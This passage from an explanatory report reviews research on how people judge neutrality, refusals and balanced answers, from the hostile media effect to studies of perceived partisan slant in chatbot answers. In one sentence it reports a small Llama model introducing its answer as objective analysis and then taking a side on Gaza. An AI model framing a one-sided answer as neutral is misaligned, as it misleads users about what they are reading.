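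In Experiment 6b, a businesswoman running for office says she can't take a side on border security spending. Some participants also read that she later reminded her husband she had always been neutral on the issue. This removed the loss of trust from declining to take a side. Trust in her rose from 3.04 to 5.02, about the same as when she openly disagreed with her audience (5.21), and participants were more willing to vote for her than in either of the other conditions. Her public words were the same with and without the private conversation, so participants can't simply have disliked an unhelpful answer or a moderate view. However, real voters rarely have access to a candidate's private conversations.

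### Whether hidden disagreement is the main reason

Later work casts some doubt on this explanation. Ruttan, Adams and DeCelles (2025), in *Indifferent or Impartial?*, ran eleven studies of people who say they are neutral. In one, 600 people read about a colleague who supported more immigration, opposed it or was neutral. They judged the neutral colleague's morality about as harshly as that of a colleague who disagreed with them (Kelly, 2026, *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*).

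The separate ratings are more mixed. In a study of a Facebook post about affirmative action, participants rated the neutral poster 4.14 for honesty on a 7-point scale and an opponent 4.64. But they rated the neutral poster 4.20 for being moral and an opponent 3.97, a difference that could be due to chance. In a few of the studies, neutral people were rated higher than opponents. The penalty also depended on the topic. Someone neutral about online courses seemed as moral as someone who agreed with the participant.

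People tend to explain their own neutrality more charitably than other people's. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral*, 59% of participants would say they were neutral if affirmative action came up at work, but only 23% privately were. Most of about 100 public relations professionals would advise a client to be neutral in a media interview about safe injection sites. When Ruttan and colleagues asked 400 people to recall a time when they or someone else had claimed to be neutral, they were more likely to attribute their own neutrality to indecision and other people's to strategy. They also overestimated how convincing their own claims had been.

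In the Facebook study, participants guessed that the neutral poster's private view was almost exactly neutral. The moral penalty remained when Ruttan and colleagues controlled statistically for that guess, and they concluded that hidden disagreement was not driving it. When they analysed possible reasons one at a time in a study about a dinner guest, apparent apathy accounted for part of the penalty and apparent strategy for none. (Strategy did play a part when they analysed the reasons together.)

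This weakens the case for concealed opposition but doesn't refute it. The control seems to have measured whether the speaker was for or against the policy, not how far the speaker's view was from the participant's, so it may have missed some perceived disagreement. The experiments also differed in set-up. Silver and Shaw's speakers mostly declined to give a view in front of an audience whose opinion was known, while Ruttan and colleagues' speakers mostly claimed to have a neutral view, often without such an audience.

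When one answer was clearly popular, their participants did suspect that a neutral person disagreed with it. In a story about a woman who complained of sexual harassment at work, participants sided with her and thought a neutral colleague privately leaned towards the man she accused. In April 2021, when most participants favoured the COVID-19 vaccine, they thought a job applicant who marked "neutral" was slightly against it. The two explanations may therefore apply in different situations. People suspect a hidden view when they can tell which view would be unwelcome, and otherwise they may just think the speaker doesn't care.

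Another experiment supports the claim about motive. Ruttan and colleagues told some of 1,500 participants that a colleague wanted to make a good impression at work. Participants who weren't told this rated a neutral colleague as more moral than one who disagreed with them, but this advantage disappeared among those who were told.

Ruttan and colleagues tested opting out of a conversation separately from claiming to be neutral, and the result is the most encouraging one for anyone who wants to stay out of politics. Participants rated the morality of a colleague who opted out of a discussion of immigration at 5.48, close to that of a colleague who agreed with them (5.74) and well above that of one who claimed to be neutral (4.44). This seems to conflict with Silver and Shaw's finding that an acquaintance lost trust by preferring not to talk politics with friends. The setting may explain the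 difference, since many people think politics doesn't belong at work. Rotman Insights Hub likewise warns that opting out may suit only some situations, such as the workplace.

### People who like neutrality

All these results are averages, and some people react the other way. *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for finding people who think neutral opinions are better in general. The questionnaire includes statements such as "taking a neutral stance is often an act of bravery". The average score among 643 Canadian students was 2.92 out of 5, so the typical student had no strong feeling either way.

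The students also rated descriptions of people whose opinions on nearly everything were either moderate or extreme. Students who preferred neutrality liked the moderate people more, and those who preferred extremity liked them less. Preferring neutrality was different from being open-minded. Students who wanted to hear both sides of an issue scored higher on intellectual humility, while those who preferred neutrality scored somewhat lower.

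In another study, 274 British students read a favourable text about the "lemphur", which they were told was a real animal. The text described its author's opinions about lemphurs as "very moderate" for some students and "very extreme" for others, but was otherwise identical. Students with a strong preference for neutrality were less persuaded by the "extreme" author and thought him less moral and less competent. The label made no detectable difference to students with a weak preference.

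If this applies to chatbots, some users will welcome a neutral answer, and a few may welcome any answer described as neutral. The second reaction is a risk because a model can introduce its answer as objective analysis and then take a side, as the small Llama model did on Gaza. But the evidence is limited, because the samples were mostly students, most of the results are correlations, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did not preregister their studies. They also studied holding a neutral opinion, which they distinguish from refusing to take a side, so someone who admires moderates may still be annoyed by a speaker who won't answer.

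### How much of this applies to chatbots

The speakers in all these experiments were people. To see concealed opposition in a chatbot's refusal to take a side, a user has to believe that the chatbot knows what its audience thinks, that there is an opinion to hide, and that someone has a motive for hiding it.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to the audience. A commercial chatbot answers millions of people with different politics, and if someone asks a neutrally worded question about the death penalty, it usually can't tell which answer they would like. In the office example, silence was informative because dissenters kept quiet more often than others. But if a chatbot declines to give its opinion to everyone, it would decline whatever its opinion was. A user who understands this would still put the chance of disagreement at 30% after the refusal.

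Many users won't reason like that, because they see only their own conversations. Some also reveal their views in their questions. A user who asks why the army isn't stopping an "invasion" at the border is in much the same position as the players in Experiment 4a, who stated their view on guns and then learned that an anonymous partner had declined to give one. And models don't always treat everyone alike. GPT-6 Luna's refusals of the neighbour emails were uneven, and a Republican who heard about that would have some reason to be suspicious.

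Silver and Shaw studied only audiences that mostly agreed with each other. They suspect that people in a mixed audience would still see the silence as strategic, but would find it harder to tell which opinion the speaker was hiding.

People can more easily believe that there is an opinion to hide. Anthropic has trained Claude not to share its opinions on abortion and gun control, so a user could fairly infer that it has some. Users who think a program can't have opinions may instead suspect the company's staff of hiding theirs. A company could try to reassure them by publishing its rules and system prompts, but it writes those for the public, so they are less convincing than a private remark to a husband.

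The company also has a motive, because it wants customers in both parties and, in the United States, may want contracts from a government that requires neutrality. That makes it more like the judge seeking re-election than the one about to retire. But Silver and Shaw suspect, though they didn't test this, that people forgive silence from judges, officials and journalists, whose jobs can require impartiality. If users come to see a chatbot as having such a job, they might not hold a refusal against it much. The result on opting out at work is consistent with this.

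Some of the reasons given in Experiment 5 would not work for a chatbot. It can't plausibly claim ignorance after explaining how death-penalty appeals work. Saying that it doesn't discuss its political opinions is like saying that one prefers not to talk politics with friends, which left suspicion almost unchanged. A balanced answer is most like saying that both sides have good arguments. That reason worked better, but the acquaintance gave it in one sentence without setting out the arguments. These experiments are therefore a better guide to refusals than to balanced answers, which people have since rated directly in studies of AI.

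Trust in a speaker is also different from perceived slant. The closest measure of perceived slant in these experiments is participants' guesses about what the speaker really believes. If people complain about chatbots because they think a refusal to take a side hides disagreement with them, then liberals and conservatives who state their views and get the same refusal should place the chatbot on opposite sides. If both groups place it on the left, they are probably relying on what they already believed about the chatbot or its maker, as participants seem to have done with the owner of the Chiefs.

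## Experiments on balanced news and balanced chatbots

Silver and Shaw's speakers said almost nothing about the issue, so participants had to guess why. A balanced answer, by contrast, gives people a text to judge. Most of what researchers know about how people committed to one side judge such texts comes from studies of the news.

### The Beirut experiment

In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's share of the blame. Of the students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or having mixed feelings. All watched the same six segments and then answered the same questions.

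| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

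Each side thought the programmes favoured the other, and inferred that the editors personally disagreed with it. That inference resembles a suspicion of concealed opposition, although these editors had broadcast plenty of material to judge them by.

People's tendency to see mixed news coverage as hostile seemed odd given an earlier experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people took mixed evidence as support for their own views. The researchers gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, which disagreed about whether executions deter murder. Each side accepted the study that supported its view, criticized the other study, and became more convinced of its position.

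Vallone and colleagues argue that people who spend years accepting evidence that supports their views and rejecting the rest end up believing that nearly all the good evidence is on their side. A report that gives both sides equal weight then looks wrong to them. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks that 80% of the good arguments favour keeping it. A balanced answer gives her side 50% of the space, which she thinks is 30 percentage points too little. An abolitionist with the opposite belief thinks the same about his side. They could agree on exactly what the answer contains and still both call it biased, because they apply different standards.

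Partisans may also disagree about what a news programme contains. The pro-Arab students recalled more favourable references to Israel than unfavourable ones, and the pro-Israeli students recalled the reverse. When Vallone and colleagues statistically controlled for what the students thought the programmes had contained, the gap in perceived bias remained large, so different standards and different perceptions both seem to contribute to it.

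Selective attention may explain the different perceptions. Perhaps partisans watch more closely when someone attacks their side, or remember the attack better because nobody rebutted it forcefully enough. Vallone and colleagues left this as an open question because they hadn't measured attention. A short written answer probably leaves less room for misperception than half an hour of television, because a reader can scroll back and count the arguments. But counting wouldn't change the mind of a reader who thinks equal space is unfair.

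In both partisan groups, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict higher saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 and 0.41). They also tended to care more about the conflict, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to knowledge and how much to emotion.

Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the coverage was balanced. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, which might suggest that the coverage was somewhat biased against Israel. But only the less knowledgeable neutral students saw such a bias, and the more knowledgeable ones fell about midway between the partisans. The two partisan groups can't both have been right about the direction of the bias, but one might have been partly right.

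The effect also depends on people caring about the subject. After the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. Few of the participants felt strongly about either man, and the election was over. In a telephone survey of 160 voters three days before the vote, 66% said the media were generally fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. A chatbot company might see something similar, with most users finding its answers fair and most of the others thinking the answers are biased against their own side.

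### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

Krismer's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), combined 46 results from 23 studies. In each study, two opposed groups rated which way a specific news item, or something like one, leaned. The average gap between the groups was g = 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. Here g is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary within a group), with a slight correction for small samples.

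If the ratings follow a bell curve, this effect means that for two people picked at random, one from each side, there is about a 68% chance that each will see the item as more favorable to their opponent's side than their opponent does. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

Krismer's result is close to that of an earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011), which covered 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.296, equivalent to a g of about 0.62. The two analyses share only 12 studies, so their agreement is reassuring.

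Hansen and Kim disagree with Krismer about involvement, meaning how much people care about the issue. Hansen and Kim found a larger effect among more involved people. Krismer found no reliable difference, and the studies he classed as low in involvement had the larger average effect (0.81 against 0.62). He objects that Hansen and Kim treated members of interest groups as highly involved and random samples as uninvolved, although a random sample may care a great deal about a prominent issue. Sindermann (2024) also finds Hansen and Kim's coding unclear. But Krismer's own method is crude, because he classed studies as high in involvement if they left out people near the middle of the scale and classed all the others as low.

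Some of Krismer's other comparisons are relevant to chatbots, though they are less certain. In 23 results, the two groups put the item on opposite sides of neutral, as in the Beirut experiment, and the average gap was 0.83. In 22 others, both groups agreed on which way the item leaned, but one thought it leaned further. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect, and the average gap was 0.35. The difference between the averages was not statistically significant after Krismer corrected for running several tests. Even if Democrats and Republicans agree on which way a chatbot leans, the hostile media effect could still affect how far they think it leans.

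A text's reach may matter too. In an experiment by Gunther and Schmitt (2004), the gap was 0.81 when the text looked like a newspaper article but only 0.12 when it looked like a student's essay. One explanation is that partisans worry about a text's effect on other people, and few other people will read a student's essay. Across all the studies, the average gap was 0.71 for high reach and 0.20 for low reach, but only five results were in the low-reach group and the difference was not statistically significant. A chatbot's answer is hard to classify because it goes to one reader, who may suspect that millions of others are getting much the same answer.

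The effect has also shrunk over time, by about 0.06 a year. The Beirut experiment is by far the oldest study and found the largest gap, 2.24, so it probably accounts for some of the trend. But most results from 2001 and 2002 were also larger than most of those from the 2010s. Chatbot users would probably react less strongly than the Stanford students did.

Published studies can exaggerate an effect if journals reject the ones that don't find it. Krismer included unpublished work and ran four statistical tests for this publication bias, none of which showed any sign of it. One test looks at how the significant p-values are distributed. Many values just below the usual threshold of 0.05 would suggest that researchers had pushed their results to reach it, but 82% were below 0.01. Krismer warns against relying too heavily on these tests, because many of the figures he used weren't the studies'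 main findings and so probably had little influence on whether the studies were published. The studies also differed greatly from one another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

Sometimes one side perceives more bias than the other. Sindermann surveyed 212 Germans without a migration background and found that those with more negative attitudes to immigrants were more likely to see coverage of immigrants as biased against their views. Dogmatism and intellectual humility made no consistent difference. Because respondents rated news coverage in general, not a particular text, the survey can't show whether they misjudged the coverage or it was actually biased.

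### The same words under another outlet's name

The Stanford students presumably knew which networks they were watching, so they may have been reacting to the networks as well as the programmes. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz (2022) separated the two by showing Americans the same short, neutrally worded reports, attributed to either CNN, which liberals tend to prefer, or Fox News, which conservatives tend to prefer. The reports described real events that both outlets had covered. The researchers ran two experiments, with 817 and 819 participants, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

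Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and rated the report's bias from 0 to 4. The figures below show how much perceived bias changed with each step towards the conservative end.

| Story | As Fox News | As CNN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police officer kills a civilian | 0.022 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| A police officer saves a civilian | −0.105 | −0.051 | 0.054 |
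| People protest against COVID-19 distancing | −0.088 | 0.144 | 0.232 |
| People comply with COVID-19 distancing | −0.150 | 0.052 | 0.203 |

Conservatives saw less bias than liberals did in the protest story when it carried Fox's name, and more when it carried CNN's. Any wording that annoyed conservatives should have annoyed them under either name, so subtracting the gap between conservatives and liberals under one name from the gap under the other removes its effect. The name accounts for the remaining difference of 0.232 points per step on the political scale. That adds up to about 1.4 points between the two ends of the scale, which is a lot when bias is rated from 0 to 4.

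The outlet's name made no detectable difference for the story about an officer saving someone's life. Distrust of a source may matter only when the subject is already controversial. For the other three stories, the effect persisted when Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz controlled for participants' opinions, from a few weeks earlier, of each outlet and of the police or distancing rules.

Their scale combined eight judgements, including whether the coverage was balanced, believable and trustworthy. None of them was about which side the report favoured, so the scale measures something closer to general disapproval than to perceived slant. Every version of the report also named an outlet, so it's unclear whether a hostile name made the report look worse or a friendly one made it look better.

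In three of the four comparisons, the outlet's name had no clear effect on whether participants would share the report on social media, and in the fourth the effect was weak. The same may be true of chatbots, in which case people could call an answer biased and still use it.

### Whose bias people object to

People say they want neutrality even when bias would help them. *When do we care about political neutrality?* (Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2018) cites American surveys in which clear majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents said they wanted electoral districts drawn without partisan bias, even if bias would win their own party more seats.

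Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested this preference in Israel. They asked 346 people to read an article about Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's response to a series of violent attacks and say whether it was biased for or against him. Participants then imagined being the editor and decided whether to demand a correction before publishing the article. Among people who had voted for left-wing or right-wing parties, 6.1% of those who saw no bias wanted a correction, compared with 20.6% of those who thought the bias helped their side and 49.3% of those who thought it hurt their side.

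Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that people treated bias against their own side as more serious, even after controlling for how strong a bias each person reported. The difference therefore did not seem to be only due to people who felt attacked seeing a stronger bias. They found further support for this conclusion in a later study that randomly assigned participants to see a message biased for or against their own side.

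Complaints therefore give a lopsided picture of a chatbot's faults. In the Israeli study, about three-quarters of the partisans who wanted a correction thought the article hurt their side. If government users of AI behave like those readers, the reporting channels the White House wants from vendors will collect far fewer reports about answers that favor the user's side than about answers that seem to hurt it. An abolitionist who approves of a one-sided list, for example, would be unlikely to report it.

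### When a complaint about balance is right

Someone who objects to a balanced text may be right rather than misled by the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues suggest that two partisans who agree that a report favours neither side may both protest against its "unwarranted" objectivity. If the evidence strongly supports one of them, that person is correctly objecting to false balance.

Neither the Beirut experiment nor the one with CNN and Fox can show whether an objection was justified, because neither compared a report that gave both sides with one that identified the side the evidence supported. Such a comparison would need a question of fact with a known answer, which rules out much of the death-penalty debate.

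DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied a chatbot that took a side. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on at least one of six topics. Some thought, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and others that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

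In the group that received no message beforehand, agreement with the original belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% of people reversed their view completely. The model shifted the views of supporters of both parties. So people will often accept a chatbot's answer to a question that experts think they can answer, even when it contradicts their own view. That is some reason to doubt that a company has to give both sides on every disputed question. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test a balanced version, so their results don't show whether people would have found one fairer.

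### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

The experiment mainly tested what happens when people think the chatbot is politically biased. Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For the last quarter, DiGiuseppe and Robison added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The facts about Altman were all true, so his record could make the same product look hostile to either party.

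The general caution had no detectable effect. The warning about training data reduced persuasion by 23%, and adding the material about Altman brought the reduction to 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). In that last group, 22.1% of people reversed their view. A claim about which party a chatbot favours therefore seems to reduce its influence much more than a notice that "AI can be biased". This fits the Israeli finding that people mind bias most when it hurts their own side.

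DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the effect did not differ significantly between strong and weak supporters of a party, or between people who trusted AI more and less. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings made this belief more common in both parties and largely closed the gap between them.

People who got the strongest warning about the chatbot wrote longer messages and argued more, according to an AI model that compared pairs of transcripts. They were not clearly more dismissive. They seem to have read the chatbot's arguments as coming from an opponent and tried to answer them.

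A 28% reduction still leaves most of the persuasive effect. The chatbot was also openly trying to change people's minds, which gave them an obvious reason to worry about its motives. A warning might matter less to someone who gets a balanced answer about the death penalty, because they have less to resist. It might also matter more, because the warning would suggest a position that the answer doesn't reveal.

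### A balanced chatbot against an opinionated one

For *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and had each discuss the question with one of three versions of a chatbot. The balanced version answered every argument with a point for it and a point against it, another always disagreed, and the third always agreed. Afterwards the students discussed the same question with a person and filled in a survey.

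| Chatbot | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | Students who changed their position |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed | 4.56 | 59% |

Students trusted the balanced chatbot clearly more than the one that always disagreed with them, and at least as much as the one that flattered them. But the chatbot that always disagreed changed the most minds, even though students trusted it least, and some praised its reasoning. A company that judged its chatbots by trust alone would miss this effect.

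These results seem to conflict with Silver and Shaw's finding that people trust an open opponent more than someone who won't take a side, but the studies differed in several ways. The balanced chatbot engaged with every argument, while Silver and Shaw's speakers mostly gave no arguments. The disagreeing chatbot was also an unusual opponent, because it was instructed to oppose whatever the student said. If a student changed sides, it did too, and one student called it unreliable for that reason. Silver and Shaw's measure of trust also favoured open disagreement, while Song and colleagues asked whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective, which favours a balanced chatbot.

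The experiment is weak evidence about politics. It had fewer than 30 students per chatbot and used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Song and colleagues chose a fairly abstract topic and say the results may not carry over to subjects tied to ideology or identity. Few people feel as strongly about economic growth as the Stanford partisans did about Beirut, so one would expect little hostility to balance here.

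### Whether an AI author seems less biased

Readers who believe that machines have no politics might be less likely to suspect a balanced text of bias if an AI wrote it. Researchers call this belief the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are more objective than humans. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, named after an American newsreader famous for being trusted, reports one of several experiments in which readers saw less bias in news when they thought an AI had written it. Its participants still trusted human journalists more and viewed them more positively.

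A label can lead readers to judge a text better in one respect and worse in another. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. According to *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025), some earlier experiments found that people preferred news by automated authors, some found that they preferred news by humans, and some found little difference.

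In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment with 505 people of varied politics, labels saying who wrote a text influenced how people judged its reasoning, even though the texts were meant to be politically neutral. The labels influenced people more than they influenced language models doing the same task. If that holds for political texts, an AI grader will tend to miss reactions that depend on who readers think wrote them.

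Most of this research compares an AI with a human journalist, but chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, so they are more likely to compare brands. A brand can benefit at first from seeming like a neutral machine, then lose that advantage when people associate its owner with a party, as the participants who read about Altman were encouraged to do. Seeing "ChatGPT" or "Grok" above an answer may then affect people much as seeing "CNN" or "Fox News" above a report does.

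### Separating the text from its source

No experiment described here gave people the same balanced chatbot answer under different names. Song and colleagues changed the chatbot's text but not its supposed author. DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what people believed about the source, but the text changed too, because people who had read a warning argued more and the chatbot responded to their arguments.

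A cleaner experiment would show readers two answers about the death penalty, one balanced and one lopsided, each under several company names. If readers called the lopsided answer more slanted whatever the name, they would be responding to the text. If supporters of the penalty saw the balanced answer as hostile under one company's name but not another's, they would be responding to the source. If some saw it as hostile under every name, that would point to their own standard of fairness. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) uses related reasoning to examine whether rewording news makes opposing readers more receptive.

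If an AI's answer seems biased because it is lopsided, the company can rewrite it. If the trouble is the company's reputation, neither a rewrite nor a good score on a test that measures only wording will help much. If a reader thinks that giving both sides equal space is itself unfair, they would be satisfied only by an answer that the other side would have good reason to call biased.

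## Which party users think an AI answer favours

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall removed the company names from AI answers and asked Americans which party each answer favoured. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or 18 each. Readers didn't know which company's model had written an answer, so they couldn't be reacting to Elon Musk or Sam Altman, and any consistent difference they saw between two models had to come from the text.

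### From single judgements to a slant score

One of the questions was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty or retain it. Harrison (2025) describes two of the answers in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because execution gives nobody a second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and added that the states remain divided. Readers saw the Alibaba answer as left-leaning. But in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Hall shows an answer to the same question from Amazon's Nova that readers placed fairly far to the right.

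Readers compared two answers to the same question. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers averaged these judgements to score each model.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose 100 readers judge the Alibaba answer, and 50 say it favours Democrats, 10 say it favours Republicans and 40 see no slant. Count each judgement as −1, +1 or 0. If D is the number who see a Democratic slant, R the number who see a Republican one and N the total, then

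slant = (R − D) / N = (10 − 50) / 100 = −0.40

A model's overall score is its average across all the questions. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, according to Fox Business, and readers saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and readers saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21.

On the simplified coding, −0.17 would mean that judgements of Democratic slant outnumbered judgements of Republican slant by 17 in every 100. That could happen if 17 readers saw a Democratic slant and 83 saw none, or if 45 saw a Democratic slant, 28 a Republican one and 27 none. The score is the same in both cases, although the second group of readers is much less satisfied.

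A score near zero has the same problem. If every Republican thought an answer favoured Democrats and every Democrat thought it favoured Republicans, their ratings would cancel out and the answer would look neutral. The Stanford students disagreed in this way about the news from Beirut, so the averages are hard to interpret without separate results for each party.

### A lean that both parties see

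Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's. They rated xAI's models second most left-leaning, although Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Across all readers, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

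The hostile media effect, in which partisans see bias against their own side, can't explain this by itself, because many Democrats said that the answers favoured their own party. Party does seem to change how much slant people see, as in the relative hostile media effect. Many of the answers probably lean left, and Republicans are probably quicker to notice it or less willing to overlook it.

Another possibility is that Americans of both parties expect AI to be liberal and rate whatever they read accordingly. This might push all the scores to the left, but it wouldn't explain why o3 scored so much further left than Gemini when neither answer carried a name.

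Because raters didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer, the scores are also a limited guide to how people judge chatbots in daily use. A Democrat who distrusts Musk might find the same Grok answer right-leaning if it were labelled "Grok".

The Alibaba answer took a side, since it favoured abolishing the death penalty. The main result, that nearly all models look left-leaning, is therefore largely about default answers, many of which took a side. It is much weaker evidence of how people react when a model declines to take one.

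### Telling the models to be neutral

The researchers tested that more directly by instructing models to be neutral. The models' answers then used more ambivalent language, including words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides", and readers saw less slant in them. The reduction was statistically significant and held particularly among Republicans, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the announcement by Westwood's Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College. Readers also trusted the neutral answers more and thought they were of higher quality.

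Westwood and colleagues report a modest increase in people's interest in using the model, and they single out Republicans as the group that reported it. That makes sense if the default answers leaned against Republicans, since they had the most to gain from a change. The survey recorded only what people said they would do after reading a few answers.

Perceived slant fell when answers were even-handed, and the side that had complained more was the one that noticed the improvement. This is the best evidence against the idea that neutrality generally backfires, because perceived slant should have stayed the same or risen if people usually saw an even-handed answer as a disguised attack.

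Silver and Shaw's results don't contradict this, because their speakers mostly gave no arguments, and Hall thinks people want to hear the arguments. He told Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post that "people really like when the model puts in the effort" to describe them all. They might like an AI much less if it refused to take a side and gave no arguments.

The comparison was also with default answers that often leaned one way, which are fairly easy to improve on. Even with an average improvement, some readers could still see a neutral answer as hostile. Stray and colleagues come closer to measuring this because they asked people on each side whether they approved of an answer.

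### The rerun in late summer 2025 and the newer models

The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Respondents saw every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they saw Grok as the furthest left. Republicans again saw more leftward slant than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats also saw a leftward slant in three of the five models shown.

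Readers had also rated the quality of the answers, and Hall sorted those ratings by whether the answer seemed to favour Republicans, Democrats or neither. Members of each party rated answers that seemed to favour their own side higher than members of the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings, by a wide margin, to answers that seemed to favour neither. This goes against the common fear that people only want a chatbot that agrees with them.

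The ratings of slant and quality may not be independent, which would weaken the result. A reader who likes an answer may call it unslanted for that reason. The test of the neutrality instruction is better evidence, because the researchers changed the answers in that test. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of the study, though a reporter, Schaul, judged the answers instead of a panel of readers. He put the study's questions to newer models, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports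 that Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in 43%. Grok 4.3 produced more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right.

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, objects that virtually no real user asks for 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The objection is fair, and Anthropic likewise said that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. But the word limit can't fully explain them, because Gemini usually presented both sides under the same limit.

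Gemini also gave both sides when Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Many readers would call Gemini's answer false balance, yet readers in 2025 had found its model family the most neutral.

### Objections to the study

The study places every answer on a line between two parties, so a libertarian who thinks an answer takes big government for granted, or a socialist who thinks it takes capitalism for granted, has no good way to say so. Hall argues that contested questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so the scores can only be used to compare answers with one another. That is a reasonable defence of relative scores, but it doesn't address complaints that fall outside the two-party line, and a model could score zero by repeating assumptions that both parties share.

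Readers also saw finished answers rather than conversations. The models had instructions to write simply and avoid the first person, which may have made their answers sound more like essays than chatbot replies. Fisher and colleagues found that most models from about the same period gave several viewpoints on opinion questions, perhaps partly because the instructions were different. Asking people to compare two answers for bias could also make them notice slant they would otherwise miss.

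OpenAI responded to the study by saying that users can customise ChatGPT and that their experiences will differ. The researchers replied that they were measuring how the default looks to users, whatever the company intended. Hall says they wanted to start with neutral questions and could study leading questions and personalisation later.

In a preliminary analysis, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 users in five states asked the same election questions with memory on and off. The shift is tiny, and two AI judges measured it, so users may not notice it. If they did, answers should look slightly less hostile to them, so the study that left out personalisation probably didn't understate people's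 complaints as a result.

The most important objection is that readers may mistake accurate information for slant. Westwood and colleagues don't believe this explains their results, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and because members of both parties and independents saw slant on many of them.

The first part of that reply is convincing for the death penalty, where a model that calls for abolition has chosen between values. It is less convincing for questions such as whether the minimum wage should "be significantly increased or remain at its current level", which Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* quotes from the study. The effect of a higher minimum wage on employment is partly a matter of evidence, and an answer could report that evidence correctly and still please one party more.

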